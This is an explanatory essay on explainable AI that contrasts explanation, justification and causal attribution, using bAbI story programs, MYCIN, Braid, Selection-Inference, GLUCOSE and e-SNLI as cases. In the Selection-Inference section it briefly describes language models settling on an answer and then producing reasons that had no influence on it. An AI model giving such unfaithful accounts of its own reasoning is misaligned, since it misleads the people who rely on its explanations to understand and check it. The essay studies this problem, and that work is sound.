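# Explaining an AI Model and Attributing Causes: What Explainable AI Surveys Mean by an Explanation

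## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable AI is the branch of research that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems to people. Most accounts credit the name to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started in 2016, but work on the problem began earlier. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a component for producing explanations, and work in the 1990s on understanding neural networks.

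Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an explanation. In AI, the word generally covers any information about what influences a model's decision, according to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025). The computer scientist Tim Miller draws on philosophy and psychology for a narrower definition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He takes an explanation to be an answer to someone's why-question, made of the few causes that matter to that question and that person. Many of the explanations the field produces meet only the broader definition.

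### Models, black boxes and the people who ask

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a score, a label or a text. Programmers write some models by hand, but most now come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody chooses the parameters individually or assigns them meanings, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. People call such a model a black box because an engineer with full access can read every parameter and repeat every multiplication, yet still be unable to explain why the model labeled a photograph "cat".

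How opaque a model is depends on who is trying to understand it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a developer who cannot follow the computation, a scientist who finds no recognisable idea behind it, and a lay user who cannot make everyday sense of it. Models other than large neural networks can also be black boxes. Martens and colleagues include random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision trees, although a patient person could read any one of the trees.

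Developers want explanations to help them find and fix errors. Managers have to defend outputs to customers. Auditors and regulators want evidence that a system complies with the law, and the people affected by a decision want to know what happened to them. These groups need different explanations. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected borrower who is given a list of the top 100 inputs but needs to know that $200 more income would have secured the loan.

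People who build explanation methods have not always had that borrower in mind. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject and found 17 papers that were on topic. One of them derived its method from social-science research on how people explain things. The sample is tiny, and they offer it only as an illustration.

### The terms

An *intrinsically interpretable model* is simple enough that its own structure can explain its outputs. For example, if a bank awards points from a one-page table, anyone can look up where the points came from. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the output, from a method or text separate from the computation that produced it. LIME, for example, fits a small, readable model to a black-box model's behaviour near one input and uses the small model as the explanation.

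Afroogh and colleagues point out that if the readable model in a post-hoc explanation matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. So the readable model either departs from the original somewhere, or nobody knows whether it does. Mattioli and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the full specification of a model and its training data would be complete but incomprehensible, and anything a person can understand leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that claims of intrinsic interpretability also need checking. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on each word. Some researchers took these for a direct view of the model's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

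An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. If a lender says it refused a loan because of "employment stability", but its model has no such input, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every calculation would be faithful but would convince hardly anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

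An explanation can help people decide well without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's answers. I think this example shows that we can't infer faithfulness from user performance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness to the user as a quality separate from the other two.

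*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more direct test, based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The observer sees an answer, once with its explanation and once without, and guesses what the model will do when the input changes slightly. If the explanation is faithful, the guesses should be better with it. This tests only behaviour, and an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that produced them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps also match. Explaining how the model reached its output requires explanatory faithfulness.

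A *justification* gives reasons why an output is correct or good, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. "The bank was right to refuse, because he had just lost his job" justifies a refusal even if the model had no information about his job. The distinction between explanation and justification comes from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), and Miller adopts it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly warns that a correct argument for the answer to a task is independent of how any model produced its output.

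An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of an input, a model or the world, to see what else changes. A bank clerk intervenes on an input by typing in a higher income, leaving the rest of the form alone and running the model again. This changes the model's input without changing anyone's actual income. Researchers also intervene inside models. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes methods for altering a model's internal representations and studying the effect on its behaviour.

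The *foil* is the outcome the questioner expected instead, the Q in "why P rather than Q?". Miller and colleagues give the example of asking why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" answers the question if the foil is leaving the window closed. It is not enough if the questioner expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well, or if they expected Ms Smith, who sat closer, to open the window.

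### Three uses of "attribution"

In social psychology, attribution means assigning causes to behaviour. In 1944 Fritz Heider, the psychologist who founded this line of research, and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller stresses that this research concerns the causes people perceive, which may not be the real ones. People treat models the same way. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) mention a translation model that keeps giving "doctor" male grammatical forms. A user may think the model believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

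*Causal attribution*, in the wider sense, means identifying the causes of any event. On one common account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. The event can be a house fire or a model's output, and authors do not always make clear which they mean. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (2021) tests whether language models can "perform causal attribution" by checking whether they assign a higher probability to a valid reason for a reply in a conversation than to a corrupted one. The event in that test is a person's reply rather than the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg use "causal attribution" to mean the chain of steps by which a model reached its decision.

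*Feature attribution* gives each feature of an input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature is one part of the input, such as the income on a loan form. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as *f* and the input as *x*. Under a condition called completeness, the numbers add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), where *x′* is a reference input chosen for comparison.

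Suppose a simple model that adds up points gives the reference applicant 640 and another applicant 571. The method then has to distribute the 69-point difference. It might assign −20 to the second applicant's income, −12 to her debts and −37 to the three months she has lived at her present address. A different reference would change these numbers, even with the same model and the same form.

Researchers disagree on the extent to which feature attribution scores are causal. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes feature attribution as varying the input to study the causal effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey argue that most methods compute associations, and that interpreting them as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

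### Two questions to ask of any explanation

An explanation can be about the model or about the world. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a borrower might ask. "Why did the system deny me credit" is about the model, while "why am I not credit-worthy" is about the world. Afroogh and colleagues argue that explainable AI by default explains the model, and they give an example where the two explanations differ. A model that predicts loan defaults may use age only to remove age-related variation from other inputs that do predict default. Age is then important to the model, even though it may have no relation to default in the world.

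Statements about a model's output also differ in whether they only list causes or answer a question someone asked. Miller criticizes much of explainable AI for only listing causes.

A single loan refusal shows that the two questions are independent. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with 600 points or more. The applicant with 571 points has a brother who scored 612 and got the loan. He has the same income and debts as she does, and has lived at his address for eight years. She might want to know why the model refused her and not him, or why she is a greater risk than he is. Someone could respond to either question with a list or with an answer.

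| | Only lists causes | Answers her question |
|---|---|---|
| **About the model** | "Income took off 20 points, debts 12 and time at address 37." | "Your forms differ only in time at address. With eight years on yours, you would have scored 612." |
| **About the world** | "Pay, debts, interest rates, illness and rents all affect whether people repay." | "Your job ends in June and his is permanent, so you are likelier to lose your income before you have repaid." |

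All four statements can be true together. The one about her job could be the most helpful thing anyone tells her, but it would still be an unfaithful account of the refusal, because the model has no input for contract length. The list of points is faithful, but two of its three items apply equally to her brother and so cannot explain why the model treated them differently. If the bank uses her brother as the reference applicant, the scores become 0, 0 and −41, and the list does explain the difference, because its comparison now matches her foil.

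People use the phrase "the difference between explanation and causal attribution" for two different contrasts. Some mean that a cause in the world does not describe how a model computed its output. Miller means that a list of causes, even a correct one, does not yet answer anyone's question. Confusing the two leads people to try the wrong fix. The rule "if someone goes somewhere then they are there" is about the world, so selecting better facts of that kind will not show what a program computed. The bank's list of points is already about the model, but calculating it more precisely would not help the applicant learn why her brother got the loan.

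## The rule "if someone goes somewhere then they are there"

ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, contains the statement that going somewhere causes a person to be there. The web page *go somewhere*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, lists the evidence that this statement is plausible as 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The page also lists related statements, such as that going somewhere requires finding a way to get there.

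The rule "if someone goes somewhere then they are there" puts ConceptNet's statement as a conditional. It can easily pass for an explanation of a program's output when the program answers questions about stories, such as this one:

> Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden. Mary went to the office. Where is Mary?

The answer is "office". Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) give a nearly identical story in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* as a sample from bAbI, a set of 20 reading-comprehension tasks they built at Facebook AI Research. They generate the stories with a simulator that works like an old text adventure game. It moves characters between rooms, records where each one is, and turns commands such as "joe go playground" into English sentences. The correct answers come from that record. The rule therefore holds in the simulated world because the programmers built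 that world to follow it, regardless of which program later reads the story.

### Three programs with the same answer

Suppose three programs read the story about Mary.

Program A keeps a table with one location for each person. Whenever it reads that someone went to a place, it writes the place next to that person's name and erases the old entry. To answer the question, it looks up Mary.

Program B has no table. It searches for sentences that contain the name "Mary" and returns the last place that any of them mentions.

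Program C ignores names altogether and returns the last place in the story.

All three programs output "office". Someone who saw only that output could give the rule as the explanation, and it would be true whichever program had run. To tell the programs apart, we have to intervene by adding one sentence to the end of the story and running them again.

| Sentence added to the story | A | B | C | Where Mary is |
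|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | office | office | office | office |
| "John went to the hall." | office | office | **hall** | office |
| "Mary thought about the garden." | office | **garden** | **garden** | office |

John's trip to the hall doesn't affect where Mary is, but it changes C's output, so C's "office" never depended on Mary having gone there. Mary's thought about the garden changes the outputs of both B and C, although nobody in that sentence goes anywhere. Only A's output still matches Mary's location.

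Some interventions would not have distinguished A from B. Deleting the last sentence of the original story changes C's output to "garden", but A and B both return "kitchen". Running more stories of the same kind may not help either. The simplest bAbI task uses only the simulator's "go" command, so every sentence that names Mary reports a move. B would get all of those stories right, so a perfect score would not distinguish it from A. Another bAbI task includes sentences like "Fred is no longer in the office". If asked where Fred was after that sentence, B would return "office".

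Another program, D, could store the sentences as they are and, when someone asks about Mary, search backwards for the last one in which she went somewhere. A and D give the same answer to every story of this kind, so changing the story can't show which one is running. An engineer would have to intervene inside the program, for instance by stopping A before the question and changing Mary's entry in the table to "hall". A would then output "hall", but D has no table to change. In the terms of the previous section, a description of A is behaviourally faithful to D but lacks explanatory faithfulness, because the steps differ.

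*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on how language models retrieve an item that the text has paired with another, such as the drink that goes with a particular person. Models were usually thought to use a positional mechanism, which finds the right pair by its place in the order of pairs, but this accounts for their behaviour only when the text contains two or three pairs. The paper proposes two additional mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the name in the question, much as B looks for "Mary". A reflexive mechanism retrieves the answer through a pointer to the answer itself.

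The paper writes each mechanism as a small causal model with one intermediate variable, and uses the model to predict how changing that variable affects which item comes out. On an unaltered text, all three mechanisms can lead to the same drink, just as A, B and C all lead to "office".

People who hear the rule may never think to ask for such an experiment. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in explanations of language models with their own understanding of the world. They think the danger is greatest with language, because readers interpret text intuitively and rarely notice how they do it. Someone who reads about Mary may well picture her walking from room to room, and on hearing the rule can easily assume that the program did something similar. That assumption is roughly true of A but wrong about C.

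### Why "office" rather than "kitchen"

Mary goes to the kitchen in the first sentence and to the office in the third. The rule on its own supports "kitchen" and "office" equally as answers.

The rule works better when the foil is "garden", because in the story John went to the garden and Mary never did. But if the questioner expected "kitchen", the rule leaves out recency (a later move overrides an earlier one) and persistence (people stay where they are until something moves them).

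*Learning to Organize Knowledge and Answer Questions with N-Gram Machines* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which recency is a separate, visible part. A neural network condenses each sentence into a three-word entry, such as "mary to kitchen" or "mary to garden", and labels it with its position in the story. Another network turns the question into a short program that searches the entries. One search function returns every match, here both the kitchen and the garden. Another returns only the latest match, the garden. The stored entries are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on which function the program uses.

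A system called KALM-RA states all of the missing parts explicitly. Wang, Fodor and Kifer (2023), in *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions*, designed it so that people could write facts and rules in near-ordinary English and have a logic program reason with them. For locations, an engineer supplies two statements. One is the rule about going: a person's travelling to a place *initiates* that person's being in the place. The other is that travelling to one place *terminates* being in another. A general law of inertia, which the system applies to every changeable fact, then connects them. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

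*holds*(*F*, *T*₂) if some action *A* happens at *T*₁, *A* initiates *F*, *T*₁ < *T*₂, and no action terminates *F* between *T*₁ and *T*₂.

Here *F* is a fact that can change, such as "Mary is in the kitchen". The story's three sentences happen at times 1, 2 and 3, and the question comes at time 4. Mary's first trip initiates "Mary is in the kitchen" at time 1, but her trip to the office terminates it at time 3, so it no longer holds at time 4. The office trip also initiates "Mary is in the office", and nothing terminates that before time 4, so it still holds. John's trip at time 2 affects only John's location. Together, the three parts of the rule give the answer "office" and exclude "kitchen".

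Persistence is only a default assumption, and later information can overturn it. *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge* (Mitra and Baral, 2016) illustrates this with a football. If Mary takes the football at time 1, the program concludes that she is carrying it at times 2 and 3. If the input also includes that she dropped it at time 2, along with a rule about dropping, the program no longer concludes that she is carrying it at time 3. In standard first-order logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so the paper uses a logic programming language that allows it. The rule about going needs the same treatment, so that someone who went somewhere is assumed to be there until the story gives a reason to think otherwise.

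### A premise in a justification

With recency and persistence added, the rule is one premise in a good justification of the answer. Mary went to the office, people who go somewhere are there, they stay until something moves them, and nothing in the story has moved Mary since, so "office" is correct.

The same argument justifies "office" when program C outputs it. But if someone adds the sentence about John and the hall, C outputs "hall", which is wrong, so no such argument can justify it. C followed the same procedure both times, so an account of how it reached the first answer should also cover the second. "It returns the last place in the story" covers both, whereas the argument about Mary only shows that "office" was right.

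The rule is also a causal attribution about the world. Mary's trip caused her to be in the office, since she would not be there if she had not gone. Someone could object that the connection is a matter of language. *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering* (2017) analyses "Mary went to the kitchen" as a movement by Mary and the beginning of a state in which she is in the kitchen. If arriving is part of what "went to" means, then the rule partly restates a definition and to that extent does not identify a cause.

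The objection has some force, but only for the moment of arrival. The meaning of "go" does not guarantee that Mary is still in the office when someone asks, and her being there now does depend on her earlier trip. Even if the rule were reclassified, it would not be an account of a program, because neither a fact about the verb "go" nor a fact about Mary's walk describes A, B or C.

### When the rule would explain a program's output

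The rule explains an output, at least in part, when the program stores the rule, applies it in producing that output, and would have produced a different output without it. Program A meets this standard. It stores the rule as an instruction to write a person's new location in the table. If a programmer deletes that instruction, the table stays empty and A has nothing to look up.

Storing the rule is not enough. Suppose the programmer of C adds a line of code that prints "if someone goes somewhere then they are there" after every answer. The program now contains the rule, but if the rule were deleted, the answer would still be "office".

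Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose A has a backup procedure that returns the last place in the story whenever the table is empty. If an engineer deleted A's main instruction, A would still output "office" through the backup, even though the main instruction may have produced that output in the original run. When a deletion doesn't change the output, the engineer needs a record of what the program did before ruling out the deleted instruction as a cause.

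KALM-RA is a clear example of a system that uses the rule. Wang and colleagues report that it needs only the two statements about travelling to reach 100% accuracy on the 1,000 test stories of the simplest bAbI task. The logic implies that without the initiation statement, the system could not derive any location for Mary, and that without the termination statement, it would place her in the kitchen and the office at once. So the rule about going explains why the system has an answer at all, and the termination statement explains why the answer excludes "kitchen".

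Even here, part of the process lies outside the rules, because a separate neural program has to work out whom pronouns refer to before KALM-RA can reason about a sentence. In one test story, Sandra and Daniel go to the bathroom, and then "they" go to the office. KALM-RA placed Daniel in the bathroom. Wang and colleagues attribute errors of this type to the pronoun program. The rule about going explains why the system answered "bathroom" given the last trip it recognised for Daniel, but not why it missed his trip to the office.

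### Expert systems

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and many of their explanations simply displayed the rules they had used. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how this worked in MYCIN, a system that advised doctors on infections. MYCIN asks the doctor questions, such as whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. In this example, the rule would identify a family of bacteria with a certainty of 0.8. Typing WHY again displays the rule that needs that result. Typing HOW and a condition's number displays the rules that established the condition, or "You said so" if the doctor had supplied the information.

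These explanations describe the computation because MYCIN produces them from the code it executes and a record of what it did. The program translates the code for its rules into English, using a template for each of about 60 basic functions. The record, called the history tree, contains every goal MYCIN has pursued, which rules it tried, whether each one succeeded and, if not, why it failed. So when MYCIN displays a rule from this record as the source of a conclusion, it did use that rule.

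Some of MYCIN's rules closely resemble the rule about going somewhere. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sorted MYCIN's rules by what makes them correct and named one group "world fact" rules. His example is "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant." This is a fact about people, but it is also a rule that MYCIN applies, so it belongs in the explanation of any conclusion the program used it to reach.

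Clancey had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the explanations left out a lot. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN doesn't contain that reason. Displaying the rule therefore explains the program's advice without justifying it. The medical reason would justify the advice, but it isn't part of what the program did. Mary's case is the reverse of displaying the rule, because a sound justification there doesn't explain how program C works.

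The rules also don't explain why MYCIN does things in the order it does. It tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and each rule's number reflects when someone entered it. If a doctor wants to know why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the answer may be that one rule has a lower number than another.

A faithful record of the rules can also be hard to use. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that such records suit the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who consult it, and that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning and add information that supports the result. A parent would probably be better off getting the story about teeth along with the tetracycline rule. But the answer would then combine a record of what the program did with a justification from outside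 it, and the parent would need to know which was which to tell whether the program itself had used the information about teeth.

### Braid

Writing every rule by hand is slow, and the rules fail when a story uses unexpected words. *Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2022) presents a system that builds logical proofs and uses neural networks to supply missing rules and match words of similar meaning. In its example, taken from a children's story, Zoey buys a mint plant and puts it near a sunny window, and the question is why she puts it there.

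Braid works backwards from the question, starting with a rule that the motive for an action is one of the person's goals that the action leads to. It then searches for Zoey's goals and for a chain of rules that connects the window to one of them. In the resulting proof, Zoey wants her plant to be healthy, light makes plants healthy, and a plant near a sunny window gets light. The story uses "put" and the question uses "place", so a neural matching function has to match the two words as having the same meaning here. Each part of a proof has a confidence score, and Braid selects the proof whose scores have the highest product.

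Three of the rules in this proof come from hand-written definitions of "buy", "put" and "sunny". A neural network generated three others, including the one about light and health, while Braid was working on the question. Kalyanpur and colleagues trained that network on GLUCOSE, a collection of everyday causal rules written by people.

The proof explains why Zoey put the plant near the window, which is an event in the story. It also describes how Braid arrived at its answer, because Braid used those rules to derive it. Without the rule about light, this proof would fail, but Braid might still reach the same answer through a different proof with a lower score.

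By the standard above, Braid's rules explain the logical steps that lead to its outputs. The proof doesn't explain why the network proposed that light makes plants healthy, or why it gave the rule a particular confidence. The reader sees a plausible sentence and a number, and the process that produced them is as opaque as in any other neural network. If Braid answered the question about Mary with a generated rule about going, the proof would show that the answer depended on that rule, but not why the network generated it.

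Kalyanpur and colleagues note that this arrangement lets a user who spots a bad rule or word match mark that one element, and the correction becomes training data for the network responsible. On a small sample of 50 questions about ten stories, Braid got 60% right, compared with 38% for the best existing systems.

### Selection-Inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) uses a language model for the reasoning itself but restricts the information it receives at each step. In the selection step, the model receives the story and the question, and picks the relevant sentences. When the model wrote out its selection freely, it often invented facts, so Creswell and colleagues had it score the existing sentences instead and took the highest-scoring ones. In the inference step, the model receives only the selected sentences, without the question or the rest of the story,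 and writes a conclusion. The system can add that conclusion to the story and repeat both steps. The last conclusion is the answer.

The restriction prevents a common failure, in which a model settles on an answer and then produces reasons that had no influence on it. The question cannot bias the inference step toward a particular answer, because that step has no access to it. Across ten reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 59% accuracy with this method, compared with 41% when it wrote out its reasoning in the ordinary way before answering and 3% when it answered directly.

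In stories about people moving around, however, the rule about going never appears. In one of the worked examples that Creswell and colleagues give the model, Daniel picks up an apple and later goes to the bedroom. The selection consists of those two facts, and the inference is that the apple is in the bedroom. That inference needs something like the rule, plus the assumption that people keep hold of what they pick up. Both remain inside the language model, so nobody can run the deletion test on the rule, because there is no stored sentence to delete. The written steps do show which facts the final inference could use.

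Those facts can be the wrong ones even if the answer is right. In one of the printed prompts for the inference step, John goes to the bathroom, then to the office, picks up a football there and returns to the bathroom. The prompt pairs the football with his first trip to the bathroom, before he had the ball. The natural conclusion, that the football is in the bathroom, is correct only because John went back. A reader could catch the mistake by checking the selected facts as well as the answer.

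Selection-Inference comes closer to the standard on ProofWriter, a different set of puzzles whose text contains rules as well as facts. The model has to select a rule, such as "if someone is nice then they eat the dog", before using it, so the rule appears in the visible steps. An experimenter could delete that rule from the puzzle and see whether the answer changed.

Even a rule that appears in the steps may not account for the conclusion. In one example from a version of the model with extra training, the selected rule is that Erin is white if she is smart and rough, and the selected facts are that she is green and rough. The puzzle never states that she is smart, but the model still concludes that she is white, which is correct only because another rule in the puzzle makes all rough things white. The selected rule and facts don't support the conclusion, so something else inside the language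 model must have contributed to it. Limiting a model's input shows what information its answer could depend on, but the model may still use that information in a way the displayed rule does not describe.

### Explaining a program by what it does

Someone could accept everything so far about A, B and C and still defend the rule, because people often explain machines by what they do or what they are for, without describing the mechanism. On this view, "people are where they last went" describes the task a story-reading program performs, and how its code works is a separate question.

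The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this kind of explanation a respectable basis with the intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises the idea by saying that if it makes sense to interpret a chess computer as believing that taking the queen will give it an advantage, that interpretation is a good theory of the computer. Dennett's essay for MIT Technology Review, *Higher Games*, compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that defeated him. Kasparov's search through possible moves had a very different shape from the machine's, but Dennett denied that this was "an entirely different means of choosing a move".

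David Marr, who studied vision, drew a related distinction between what a system computes and why, and the procedure and hardware it uses to do so. A description of what a system computes can be correct even if nobody knows the procedure.

The defence is right about programs A and D. They work differently, but "it returns the place where the person last went" describes both, and anyone who knows this can predict either program's output for a new story. That description is more helpful than the code to a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the program.

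But a description at this level is a claim about what the program would output for many different stories, and it can be false. The sentence about John shows that it is false of C, and the sentence about Mary's thoughts shows that it is false of B. The single output "office" fits "it returns the place where the person last went" and "it returns the last place in the story" equally well. So we still need the interventions in the table at this higher level, but they now test what the program does rather than how it works.

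Appealing to purpose doesn't avoid this either. If C's programmer intended it to keep track of people, the rule correctly describes that aim and may explain why the programmer wrote C. But it doesn't explain why C outputs "hall" when John moves, because C is then failing to do what its programmer wanted.

The rule would also need rewording to describe competence, because its original form fits a program that answers "kitchen" just as well as one that answers "office". A testable version would be that, for any person in the story, the program returns the last place that person went, unless something has moved them since. Testing it means varying the stories by adding other people's movements, places that characters only mention or think about, and statements that someone is not in a place.

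Early chatbots often failed such tests. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's January 2023 update to ChatGPT fixed some of its errors on bAbI questions, but that it still answered wrongly when the same stories were slightly changed. In one story, Mary picks up an apple in the kitchen, then walks to the bedroom and on to the garden. ChatGPT replied that the story did not specify where the apple was.

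Models have since become much better at this. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, now outperform people at keeping track of things in natural-sounding stories. In one of the simplest stories, Dora puts a book into a basket and then checks her phone, and the question is where the book is. Results over many such stories are the right kind of evidence for a claim about competence. For direct questions, the study instructs the models to reply with a single word and no reasoning. The scores therefore measure the models' output and don't show whether a model found "basket" by its position in the text, its connection with the book or some other means.

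## Explanations written by people: GLUCOSE and e-SNLI

Language researchers have paid thousands of people to write down everyday knowledge like the rule about going somewhere, and they usually call the results explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 collections of explanatory text. Researchers use these collections as extra training material, as examples for models that have to write explanations, and as a standard for grading what those models write.

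Most of these collections contain explanations of why a label is the correct answer for an input. A person can write such an explanation without any model. GLUCOSE contains explanations of events in children's stories, which are even further from a model's output than labels are.

### Gage turns his bike

In *GLUCOSE*, Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) wanted to record what readers infer from a simple story. In one example, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee.

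A worker takes one sentence, such as "Gage turned his bike sharply", and fills in a form with ten parts, called dimensions. Five cover what came before the event in the sentence: another event that caused or enabled it, a motive, where things were, who had what, and any other condition that made it possible. The other five cover what followed: another event, an emotion, and changes in location, possession or other properties.

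In the entry for Gage, the earlier event is the car turning in front of him, and the motive is that he wanted safety. Being close to the car and having a bike made Gage's own turn possible. The change of location is that he ended up further from the car. Four of the ten dimensions don't apply.

Every answer has two versions, one about Gage and one about people in general. The general version of his motive is that wanting safety causes or enables someone to move away from something dangerous. "If someone goes somewhere then they are there" would fit easily under change of location.

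Mostafazadeh and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "inference rule" and "explanation" interchangeably, for rules that explain a sentence's causes and effects. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "explanation", because an effect doesn't usually explain its cause. Gage's fall, for example, doesn't explain the turn that helped cause it.

GLUCOSE also cites Miller's point that people choose which causes to mention according to the context, so it ties every entry to a particular story. But workers fill in every dimension that applies, without being asked a particular question. In Miller's terms, the completed form is closer to causal attribution for an event in the story.

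The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to score at least 90% on ten multiple-choice questions before they could start, and an expert rated their work and sent them advice. Pilot studies began with 18 dimensions, which the researchers cut to ten. They also merged "causes" with "enables" because workers often disagreed about which one applied. In total, 371 workers produced about 670,000 statements and rules on 4,881 stories. They earned an average of $1.60 for each form, which took almost nine minutes.

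Mostafazadeh and colleagues then tested whether models could fill in the form for new stories. Human judges scored each answer from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct). On the fifth dimension, "other conditions", the language model GPT-2 averaged 0.6 without any training on GLUCOSE. T5, a model of similar size trained on GLUCOSE, averaged 2.5 for statements about the story, the same as people's answers. General rules were harder, and for changes in properties other than location and possession, T5's rules averaged 1.7 and people's averaged 2.7.

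In one test story, Karen makes a lasagna, nobody at the party wants it, and she eats it for a week. For location, T5 answered that Karen was in the kitchen, which enabled her to make the lasagna. A person gave the same answer. The judges would give this answer the same score whether T5 had inferred where Karen was or had only learned that "lasagna" often appears near "kitchen". Their scores show that T5 can explain stories well, which was the aim of the project, but not how T5 produces its explanations.

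### Why a race track is not in a yard

e-SNLI comes closer to explaining models, because its explanations are about labels that models also predict. It builds on SNLI, a set of 570,000 pairs of sentences. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither.

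In one pair, the premise is that a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track, and the hypothesis is that a white race dog runs around his yard. The label is "contradiction". The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected the explanations in *e-SNLI* by showing workers the two sentences and the correct label. Workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The researchers searched the results for empty formulas, such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and had workers replace the 11% of explanations that matched. From a sample of 1,000, they estimated an error rate of just under 10%.

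The workers were explaining why two sentences stand in a certain relation, and the sentence about race tracks justifies its label well. But Camburu and colleagues also present their collection as a way of "obtaining full sentence justifications of a model's decisions". Justifying a label is different from explaining why a model chose it. The difference is easy to miss because the label "contradiction" looks the same whether a person or a model assigned it, so readers can mistake a good reason for the label for the model's reason.

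A model can often get the label right for quite different reasons. In SNLI, the words "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses labelled "contradiction", and "outdoors" mostly in those labelled "entailment". Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. The network cannot be using the fact that race tracks are not in yards, because the track is mentioned only in the premise, which the network was not given.

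e-SNLI also describes a network trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. Only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, which suggests that it is much harder to produce a correct explanation from word cues than a correct label. But a system could still get its label from a cue like "sleeping" while the part that writes the explanation uses both the premise and the hypothesis.

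### Training a model to write explanations

The first full system that Camburu and colleagues built has a shared network that reads both sentences, a classifier that picks the label, and a separate part that writes an explanation for that label. Training reduces a weighted sum of two penalties:

*L* = *α* *L*(label) + (1 − *α*) *L*(explanation)

*L*(label) is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and *L*(explanation) is high when the part that writes explanations gives the worker's words a low probability. The weight *α* was 0.6. Neither penalty compares the explanation with what the classifier did. If the classifier relied on the word "sleeping", writing this in the explanation would increase *L*(explanation), because the workers had written about the meaning of the sentences. The system therefore learns to write what people would say about the label.

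This system labelled about 84% of test pairs correctly, the same as a version without explanations. Among the first 100 test pairs, it got 80 labels right, but only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. On MultiNLI, a similar set of sentence pairs from more varied sources, it got 57% of labels right, but only about 2% of its explanations for those correct labels were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic. The classifier could evidently label pairs correctly without the information missing from the written explanations.

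Camburu and colleagues also tried the opposite order, in which one network writes an explanation and a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. In the best version, 64% of the explanations were correct, and label accuracy fell only slightly, to about 82%. They conclude that a correct label from this system is more likely to be based on the right reasons.

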